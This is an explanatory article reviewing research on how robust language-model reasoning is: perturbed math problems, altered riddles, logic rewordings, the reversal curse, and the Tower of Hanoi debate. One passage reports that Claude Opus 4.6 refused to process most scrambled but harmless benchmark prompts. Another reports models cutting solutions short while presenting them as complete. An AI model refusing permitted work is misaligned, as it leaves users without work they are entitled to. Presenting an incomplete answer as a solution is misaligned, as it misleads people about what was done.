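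Different prompts gave some clues about the rest. The decline of phi-2, a small Microsoft model, disappeared when it could write a short program and leave the sums to a computer, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic. The model gemma-2b improved when the worked examples in the prompt listed all the given quantities first, so perhaps it had been losing track of which number belonged to which object. Only two of the eight models left Długosz and colleagues with no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

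The re-evaluation considerably weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. A decline that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 originals are too few to detect small effects. The re-evaluation covered only open models, whose weights anyone can download, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It didn't test the four OpenAI models or the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't affect the 65% result.

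Newer models seem to handle such clauses much better. In August 2026, Golsefid took the same 100 questions and had a language model paraphrase them, add noise and insert irrelevant sentences, at up to five levels of severity. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini answered 98% of the originals correctly. It averaged about 97% on both the paraphrases and the questions with irrelevant sentences, with heavier changes given more weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly stable. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, fell from 89% to 68% when irrelevant sentences were added.

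The comparison with 2024 is rough, because these sentences may have been easier to ignore than Apple's clauses. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them.

Even o4-mini did poorly on a different change, in which Golsefid rewrote some questions to rest on an impossible premise. The right response was to point this out. The three commercial models did so in only 7–8% of cases and mostly calculated a number in the rest, though they identified missing information more than nine times in ten. They seem to have applied a procedure without checking whether it fit the question, but the prompt required a final number in a fixed format, which surely encouraged them to produce one. The small phi4-mini, which wrote out its working, flagged 47% of the impossible premises.

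### Scrambled examination questions

School problems are now too easy to separate the best models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and altered the text in 13 ways that a program can reverse exactly. They left the numbers alone, which avoids the trouble with GSM-Symbolic. Some changes affected individual words, such as adding "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or replacing words with their opposites and listing what each one now meant. Others reversed the word order, interleaved two problems letter by letter, or laid the text out in a zigzag across a grid. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt included the rule in plain English.

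Averaged over all 13 changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open models did far worse, with Nvidia's Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B losing 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but this figure doesn't measure its reasoning, because the model refused to process most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions.

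The open models' drops in accuracy are weaker evidence against reasoning than they seem. All the models handled the changes of vocabulary fairly well, and the worst failures came when letters were out of their usual order. Text interleaved letter by letter doesn't split into the usual tokens, so the model receives unfamiliar fragments. On the 2024 paper, Gemini solved 99% of the problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 solved 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both layouts, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

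Each answer was also limited to 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. A model could therefore fail without making a mathematical mistake if it used most of its tokens unscrambling the question.

In a second experiment, the prompt contained several unrelated problems in ordinary text, and only the last one counted. Every open model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on that problem as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models lost less accuracy. Golikov and colleagues examined some of the open models and found that 10–16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems and their solutions. This failure is easier to attribute to the models, since the text needed no decoding.

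### The same logic in harder words

Instead of rearranging the letters, one can restate the premises. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, rewrote puzzles about formal logic, family relations, number series and walking directions in forms that they considered logically equivalent. They tested six large models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, o4-mini, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the results of four of them on the logic puzzles, with no worked examples in the prompt:

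| Model | Plain wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning mode | 82% | 69% |

Borah and colleagues report an average drop of 28.8% for all six models over all the puzzles, but that figure matches the average for the four models in the table. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about 46%, which would bring the average for all six to about 34%. These are percentages of the original score, so GPT-5's fall from 98% to 56% counts as a 43% drop.

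However, many of the rewritten puzzles changed more than the wording. The direction puzzles gained detours that cancel out, such as six kilometres north and later six south, so the solver has more steps to follow to reach the same destination. Some of the number series had their numbers replaced with 32-character codes, which a model could hardly decode unless it had memorised them.

Rewording changed the meaning of some of the family puzzles. "A is the brother of B" became A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. But B's sister-in-law may be the sister of B's wife, in which case A may not be B's brother. Two students scored up to 99% on average, presumably because they chose the intended reading.

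The logic puzzles come closest to a fair test, yet even there an equivalence can fail. In one of the published examples, "Humans are mammals" turns into a denial that, if something isn't an animal, then some human isn't a mammal. Call the first part $P$ and the second $Q$. Denying a conditional in classical logic means accepting its first part and rejecting its second:

$$\neg(P\to Q)\;\equiv\;P\land\neg Q$$

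The new sentence implies that humans are mammals, but it also implies that something isn't an animal. This addition is probably harmless, because everything that followed from the old premise still follows from the new one. But it shows how hard the sentence is to parse, and few people would get through several premises like this without writing anything down.

The drop in the table is still too large to dismiss. GPT-5 could solve nearly all of these puzzles when they were worded in plain English, and it had been trained to work through problems at length. Its skill in logic evidently depended partly on how the premises were phrased.

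Borah and colleagues also argue that obfuscating a puzzle makes models fall back on memorised text. They cite a standard memorisation detector, which gave stronger signals for the rewritten puzzles than for the originals when applied to the small model Llama 3.1 8B. But the researchers had only just written the new wording, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it. The detector was more likely responding to some other feature of the convoluted prose.

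### Riddles without a trick

Most of these changes make a familiar problem look strange, but making a new problem look familiar may be more revealing. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Changing the second "Friday" to "Monday" removes the puzzle, because Monday comes three days after Friday.

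Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each of them in this way. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones. The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but 50.7% of the altered ones, while the people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

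Fascendini and colleagues tested memory by giving each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models could reproduce as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The most telling result is that the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the more likely it was to fail on the altered version. Poor logic in general would have hurt performance on both versions. A model that retrieves answers by resemblance would do better on the original and worse on the altered version, just as the toy translator that knows "kitten" goes wrong on "kitchen".

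In the models' defence, text in this style nearly always does contain a trick, and asking how an event was possible implies that there is something to explain. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever one calls this habit, the models didn't check whether the content called for a trick. That seems right for the cowboy, where checking takes only a moment's counting. It is less convincing for altered riddles like "What do you call a fly with wings?", where a sensible person might also suspect a catch. People also had an advantage, because they saw both kinds of question in one sitting and could notice that some were trivial, while the models saw each question alone.

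None of the nine models used extended reasoning. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, while the human participants had no time limit. The experiment therefore tested answers that models produce more or less immediately. A reasoning model that could count the days before answering might well arrive at the correct answer, Monday.

There is some reason to expect this, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90% on a set of everyday questions (described below) that included similar traps. But longer thinking doesn't always help. In the experiment with typing errors, the errors lowered GPT-5.4's scores on four tests by an average of 14.7 percentage points with its reasoning mode on, and 9.3 points with it off.

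### Whether people pass the same test

The sceptical argument assumes that human reasoning survives a change of wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested this with 433 short questions about everyday situations. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The answer is still north, and it would be the same for a nearby object such as a painting, but both people and models did better with distant cities than with nearby objects. In another, some soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models tended to answer that it gets warmer.

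The 142 participants averaged 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Studdiford and Lupyan compared them with 46 models and found similar patterns of error throughout. Google's Gemma-4-12b matched people most closely. Its results across the 22 combinations of topic and question format had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. People in a second group later retried the questions they had answered wrongly, and they tended to repeat their mistakes. Some even wrote justifications for them.

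Changing a single noun in a question could sharply change how many people answered it correctly. With coffee on the table and the stove on, 79% correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. Older experiments also suggest that people may apply a rule of the form "if P, then Q" correctly in one setting and fail with it in another. People know how to tell even numbers from odd ones, yet they often mistake 798 for odd, and many who get it right still judge it "less even" than 400.

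To find out where the likeness comes from, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' *attention heads*, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. They ran a question such as the one about the painting north of Ali, then replaced one head's output with what the same head had produced for a slightly different question. The other question differed either in the relation (south instead of north), which changes the right answer, or only in the object (a mountain instead of a painting), which doesn't. A head counted as sensitive to abstract structure if the replacement affected the model's choice more when the relation differed, and as sensitive to content if it had more effect when only the object differed.

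They then switched off groups of heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers resemble people's much less than switching off the same number of random heads did. Switching off the most abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off random ones. The same held on average across the best 15 models.

This is good evidence about the source of the likeness, but it doesn't show that the models lack abstract processing, because Studdiford and Lupyan also found heads that respond to abstract structure. Since people's answers vary so much with content, heads that respond to content were always the most likely to reproduce that variation.

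Some of the shared errors may come from picturing the wrong scene rather than from faulty reasoning. Someone who hears about stew and a stove will probably assume that the speaker mentioned the stove for a reason, and picture the stew cooking. The answer "warmer" follows from that scene, but the question describes a different one. This explanation works poorly for the compass questions, because no natural reading of them puts the painting to the south.

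The shared errors undermine the argument that a system doesn't reason if it fails to generalise across wordings, since the same argument would show that people don't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday matters, and that this usually works well because the right answer to an everyday question so often depends on particulars. That is plausible for quick judgements, but extending it to everything people can do would be an exaggeration, since the same person can stop, draw a map and see that the painting hasn't moved. On the process definition of reasoning, a system can have a rule and still use it irregularly.

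This similarity to human error is not reassuring for people who rely on a model's answers, because human checkers are least likely to catch the errors they would also make.

The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. They resembled the human participants less than weaker models did, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the improvement comes from patterns better suited to the task, not from more abstract representations, but they couldn't examine the insides of these models and have no direct evidence.

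### When textbook logic and everyday sense disagree

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues found that the best models tended to follow formal logic where it departs from common sense. If these models only had better everyday patterns, one would expect them to follow common sense instead. The researchers wrote 200 short arguments in ten argument patterns and asked models whether the conclusion followed. In four of the ten, textbook logic and ordinary judgement agree, and reasoning models did almost perfectly on the valid ones.

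In the other six, classical logic and everyday judgment disagree. In classical logic, it follows from 2 + 2 not being 5 that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. This is because logic books define "if A, then B" as "either not A, or B", which is true whenever A is false. Hardly anyone would accept this inference in conversation. People also make inferences that logic doesn't support. If you were told that you may have cake or fruit, you would naturally conclude that you may have cake, but this inference isn't valid in standard systems of logic.

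Ozeki and colleagues measured which side a model takes with a score called *formalist bias*. There are 120 arguments on which the two standards disagree. If a model follows the textbook on $F$ of them and everyday judgement on $E$, its score is

$$\text{FB}=\frac{F-E}{120}$$

A model that gives the textbook answer 90 times and the common-sense answer 30 times scores 0.5. The four reasoning models, all open, accepted nearly every argument like the blue-car one. Ordinary models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with one of the reasoning models. When told to use strict formal logic, most models scored close to 1. When models were asked what people would naturally infer, their answers moved towards common sense, but no score fell below about −0.65, and OpenAI's two open reasoning models stayed near zero.

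The exact scores deserve some caution because the labels for everyday judgement came from the researchers and the literature in logic and linguistics, not from a large survey of ordinary people. The blue-car result is still striking. A model that judged conclusions by whether their content was plausible would have rejected this one, but these models accepted it because of its form. In one published chain of thought, a Qwen model replaced the statements with letters, rewrote the conditional as "not P or Q" and answered yes.

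Sceptics have said language models can't do this, at least with short arguments of a standard kind. But the result may also have something in common with the riddle about the horse called Friday. A question about whether statement B follows from statement A looks like a logic exercise, and the models treated it as one even when the prompt had asked for something else. Applying a formal rule correctly and recognising when to use one seem to be separate skills, and training on mathematics and code mostly rewards correct application.

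## Whether known steps are combined correctly, and for how long

A pupil who knows her times tables and can carry a digit may still get 347 × 682 wrong. She may not know how to combine those steps into a long multiplication, or she may know the method but have miscopied a digit. Tests of language models often can't separate these two causes, because a bigger problem usually needs both a new arrangement of steps and more of them. Sceptics tend to attribute the resulting errors to ignorance of the method, while their critics attribute them to slips in carrying it out.

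### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented each calculation as a *computation graph*. Every value is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values that produce it. For 7 × 49, the starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9, and the rest follow in layers:

| Layer | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 9 | 63 |
| 1 | 7 × 4 | 28 |
| 2 | last digit of 63 | 3 |
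| 2 | carry from 63 | 6 |
| 3 | 28 + 6 | 34 |
| 4 | write 34 in front of 3 | 343 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from a starting digit, and the graph's depth is its highest layer, here 4. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider, but the operations stay the same. A system that had learned the operations and how to combine them should therefore handle larger graphs than it saw in training.

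The models of 2023 did not reliably combine known steps correctly. ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest problems, which had up to five digits in each number. Accuracy fell in the same way on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers.

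Lack of training wasn't the explanation. Dziri and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples, in this case about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It then answered new questions of the sizes in its training set almost perfectly, but did very badly on larger ones. Including the full written working in the training examples didn't improve its results on larger problems. Neither did training for much longer, which cost $50,000 with the answers alone and another $40,000 with the working included.

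To find out how the model got its correct answers, the researchers searched the training data for each partial calculation in its working. For example, the steps in 7 × 49 that lead to 34 also occur in 7 × 349. Partial calculations from correctly solved problems had appeared in training significantly more often than those from failed ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of the graph to pieces they had already seen, without learning the general method. They also found that 82.3% of the correct answers to problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number came with at least one mistake in the working, so the model can't have got those answers simply by following the steps it wrote.

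This is good evidence that familiarity helped, but a model could use a general method and still carry it out more reliably on familiar numbers. The team's error analysis partly supports this possibility. When an intermediate value was wrong, the cause was more often an earlier mistake carried through a correct operation than a new mistake. Dziri and colleagues took this to mean that the models could perform single steps but not compose them. But someone who knows the method and makes a mistake early on would also produce this pattern.

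The claim that models can't compose operations looks much weaker for the reasoning models of 2025. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a starting number $C_0$ and two lists, $A$ and $B$, and asked them to apply

$$C_{i+1}=A_iC_i+B_i$$

once for every entry. All three models became less accurate as the lists grew, but along a curve that Raju and Netrapalli could derive from the build-up of small errors in the network. They argue that the models can compose the operations, partly because written steps extend what a transformer can compute, and that noise spoils long calculations. They did find some evidence that models use inconsistent procedures for arithmetic, so the older suspicion isn't entirely out of date.

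### Facts that work in one direction

Some combinations need only one step. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on such a fact in only one order often can't answer a question that requires the reverse order.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as the composer of a fictitious work, *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest model supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. Models trained with the name first failed to supply the name when given the description, and they assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, paraphrased sentences and more data made no difference.

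The effect was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten tries at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

A model such as GPT-4 can reverse the sentence about Tom Cruise's mother if it is in the prompt, so the models don't seem to lack an elementary rule of logic. The failure occurs with facts stored in the weights during training, and people have a similar difficulty, since few of us can recite the alphabet backwards at normal speed. Good pattern matching wouldn't produce this failure either, because texts that give a fact in one order often give it in the other, and a system that had learned this would raise the probability of the reversed sentence. Berglund and colleagues included some facts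 in both orders to teach the models this regularity, but the models still didn't apply it to the remaining facts.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the trouble is in how models store facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that the curse persists after training on trillions of tokens, but that also training on reversed text, with names left intact, greatly improves reversal. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments that separate word order from the meaning of a relation. The models had learned what makes one relation the inverse of another, but failed to reverse facts because they had also learned to predict from left to right. Training on facts in both orders made the models nearly as accurate in one direction as in the other.

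Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that a model learns the reverse direction only if training makes it predict the missing name. They also found that the forward and reverse versions then appear to be stored separately in the network. If so, such remedies give the model a second fact to remember and don't teach it to reverse the first one.

The reversal curse therefore still applies to left-to-right models in 2026, though users notice it less often when the training text states a fact in both orders. A reasoning model may get around it by listing candidates in its chain of thought. Once the model has written that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, that fact is in its input, and it can use the fact in either direction.

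### Apple's four puzzles

To test how long a model can follow a procedure, researchers need a task with a simple method and an adjustable length. The Tower of Hanoi is a natural choice. It has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is to move the $n-1$ smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk thus doubles the work and adds one move, which gives a minimum of

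$$2^n-1$$

moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues tested models on this puzzle and three others. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces sit in a row with one gap, and the two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks. The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move.

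On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks.

Two further results surprised Shojaee and colleagues more than the collapse. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping.

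Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, even though it takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains fewer examples of the larger river puzzles. If they are right, the models depend on familiarity, but the failure could also be due to the river puzzle allowing more choices at each move.

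Gary Marcus took the results as support for his long-standing view. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), he wrote that even the newest reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

### A joke, a correction and a replication

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen attributes the collapse to limits on output length, points out that some of the river puzzles have no solution, and reports that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

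Lawsen had meant the paper as "obvious satire", as he explains in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. According to the news site The Decoder, the paper was full of errors and Lawsen found the attention it got "kind of scary". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used the fact that it was a joke against people who had cited it as a refutation. But Claude and Lawsen made several separate points, and some of them hold up.

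The objection about River Crossing is correct. Under the rules, a boat that holds three can't take more than five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested six or more and counted every attempt as a failure. They removed these cases in a revised version, and replied that the models had mostly failed by the time the puzzle reached three pairs, which can be solved.

The objection about output limits mostly fails. Lawsen's original draft assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which Lawsen later corrected. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for eight disks needs some 2,550 tokens, far below the 64,000 allowed. The limit would matter only from about 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before that. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also found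 that, in failed attempts at eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move came at around move 40, too early for the output limit to explain it.

Some models did stop on purpose, though. In one output that Lawsen quotes, the model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluator METR, thought it was good judgement for a model to avoid writing out thousands of error-prone moves. That could explain the shrinking effort, but presenting a wrong list as the solution is still a failure.

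The short program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lawsen ran only a few trials. Many programming courses include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that works by approximate retrieval could produce one too. Shojaee and colleagues gave this possibility as a reason for not allowing tools.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, the Spanish team asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. According to The Decoder's summary, this worked fairly well up to seven disks and collapsed from eight. So long outputs weren't the whole problem, but slips could still have accumulated, because an eight-disk solution needed all 255 moves to be right. Two copies of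 the model taking turns did worse, making few illegal moves but often going back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal.

The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that the models in Apple's study had failed to solve. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

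Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs takes only a simple routine because the boat in that version holds four people. One pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. Still, a model that can repeat this routine for 200 moves without a mistake has no general inability to produce long solutions. The difficulty of each move matters as well as the number of moves.

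### What small slips add up to

Suppose a model knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that it solves the puzzle is

$$S_n=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

Even tiny error rates then have large effects:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
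| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the probability of success, since $S_{n+1}=p\,S_n^2$, where $p$ is the probability of getting a move right and $S_n$ is the probability of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks. A model that gets 99% of its moves right solves most five-disk puzzles but hardly any eight-disk ones, although its understanding of the puzzle is the same. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse.

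The same arithmetic has a more optimistic side, which is the subject of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with a success rate $s$ is

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 690 steps, and with 99.99%, about 6,900. The last improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps.

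Dziri and colleagues had already proved a more general version, which allows for recovery. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of an error at each step and $c$ the greatest probability of getting back to the right value after one. As the number of steps grows, the probability of a correct result then falls to at most

$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}$$

They assumed that $c$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by luck, and this puts the ceiling close to zero. A model that checks its work can recover from errors more often than it would by luck. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $c=0.09$, the ceiling is 90%. The near-zero ceiling therefore applies to models that don't notice their mistakes, and the theorem doesn't show that every language model must fail on long tasks.

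Apple's results fit the simple formula in one respect. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would be expected to solve about 3% of the puzzles with nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues saw its performance collapse at nine disks.

Other results don't fit the formula. If slips were independent and the first one came at around move 40 on average, the accuracy per move would be about 97.5%, and the model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its slips must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also saw Claude get past move 100 with ten disks but fail before move 50 with twelve, whereas under the formula the first error should come at about the same point in both. A low error rate per move also can't explain the failures on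 11-move river puzzles, which a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve about 90% of the time.

### Errors that aren't independent

Apple's team tried to rule out random slips by setting DeepSeek-R1's *temperature* to zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token. R1 then collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. But a temperature of zero removes only the randomness in choosing a token, and the network's calculation can still be slightly wrong.

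Raju and Netrapalli built their theory around such errors. At each step of a long, repetitive task, a transformer has to attend to the few tokens that matter and disregard many similar ones. If it gives each of the others a little too much weight, the effects add up over the length of the text, because similar tokens tend to push the result in similar directions. When the total crosses a threshold, the model writes the wrong token.

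In the resulting formula, the accuracy $a$ depends on the length of the task $c$ (a different $c$ from the one above) and two numbers that vary with the model and the prompt. One is a noise rate $r$, and the other, $q$, counts the directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong:

$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function. For $q=2$ the formula reduces to $a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r=0.0001$, this gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent slips that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% for longer with accumulating noise than with independent slips, then falls faster.

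Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, unlike the formula for independent slips, but it failed completely in one case, for which they proposed additional causes. Its two adjustable numbers also give it some freedom to fit a smooth decline. Still, it can explain why accuracy per step falls as a task gets longer without assuming that the model stops following the method.

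A model's earlier mistakes can also affect its later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy per step isn't constant over long tasks. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who attribute part of the decline to models being more likely to make mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. Hiding the earlier steps is an obvious remedy. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the solution method, split each puzzle into single moves and made a separate request for each move, showing the model only the current position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once.

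For the Tower of Hanoi, the errors that remained were spread evenly across moves. OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time, even with 12 disks. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer works well on errors like these. If each answer is wrong 8% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong about 1.8% of the time.

In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, nearly all the errors came from a few positions. Most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 got some wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If 60% of the answers give the same wrong move, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time. Since each request doesn't include what came before, the model has no way to recover from the mistake.

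These errors are better evidence for the sceptics than the collapse is. The prompt contained the full method, each request was for one move, and there was no long history to confuse the model. A model applying the method with a little random noise would not keep getting the same move wrong. Different models also had trouble with different positions, so those moves aren't hard in themselves. Something in each model's training evidently affects how it applies a rule to particular cases.

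Yet the models could often get the difficult moves right, depending on the position they started from. Pushkin and Abbé had them predict eight moves ahead, which can reveal that a bad move leads to a dead end. They also combined predictions that started from several nearby positions. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, which take 195 moves, in 76% of runs. Requests for strictly one move at a time had failed beyond 11 pieces of each colour. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 of each colour.

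### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5" no longer have the problem Apple found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) dates from April. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, though Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The newest model Pushkin and Abbé tested was GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and still describes a sharp collapse, but its OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, is also older than GPT-5.5.

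His claim is plausible, since a small gain in accuracy per move would shift the collapse by several disks. Subbarao Kambhampati would expect that too. He calls the point at which a model stops following the steps reliably its "inference horizon", and he accepts that newer models have pushed it further, though unevenly. So a better score on ten disks wouldn't by itself settle which of them is right about how the models work. Knowing where the first errors occur, and whether they recur in the same positions, would help more.

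*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests a language model on MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a file into a short code. One wrong bit anywhere spoils the result. The model runs MD5 through 196 dependent tool calls, and the experiment reduces arithmetic errors by repeating the elementary operations and comparing the answers. The paper presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. The result suggests that enough checking can make a long chain of steps dependable, which isn't quite the same as the model completing the chain reliably in one go.

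Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task that no model could have memorised. A computer generates a random formula with many terms. Each term equals 1 if a few particular switches are all on, and 0 otherwise. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms equal 1. The model is given the first $g$ terms and a set of examples, and has to find the next term.

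Suppose the known terms give 1, 0 and 1 in one example. The two 1s cancel, so if the output is 1, the unknown term must be 1, and all its switches must be on in that example. Repeating this for other examples narrows down which switches belong to it. The model has to combine the known terms with the examples, because the known terms alone provide no information about the next term, and the examples are of little use without the known terms.

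Both small and frontier models became much worse at finding the next term as the number of known terms grew, though the decline came later for frontier models. The models were given all the earlier terms correctly, so mistakes in their own previous answers didn't cause the decline. But a model has to work out far more values for each example with 100 known terms than with five, so the failure may again come from the length of the calculation rather than an inability to see how the parts fit together.

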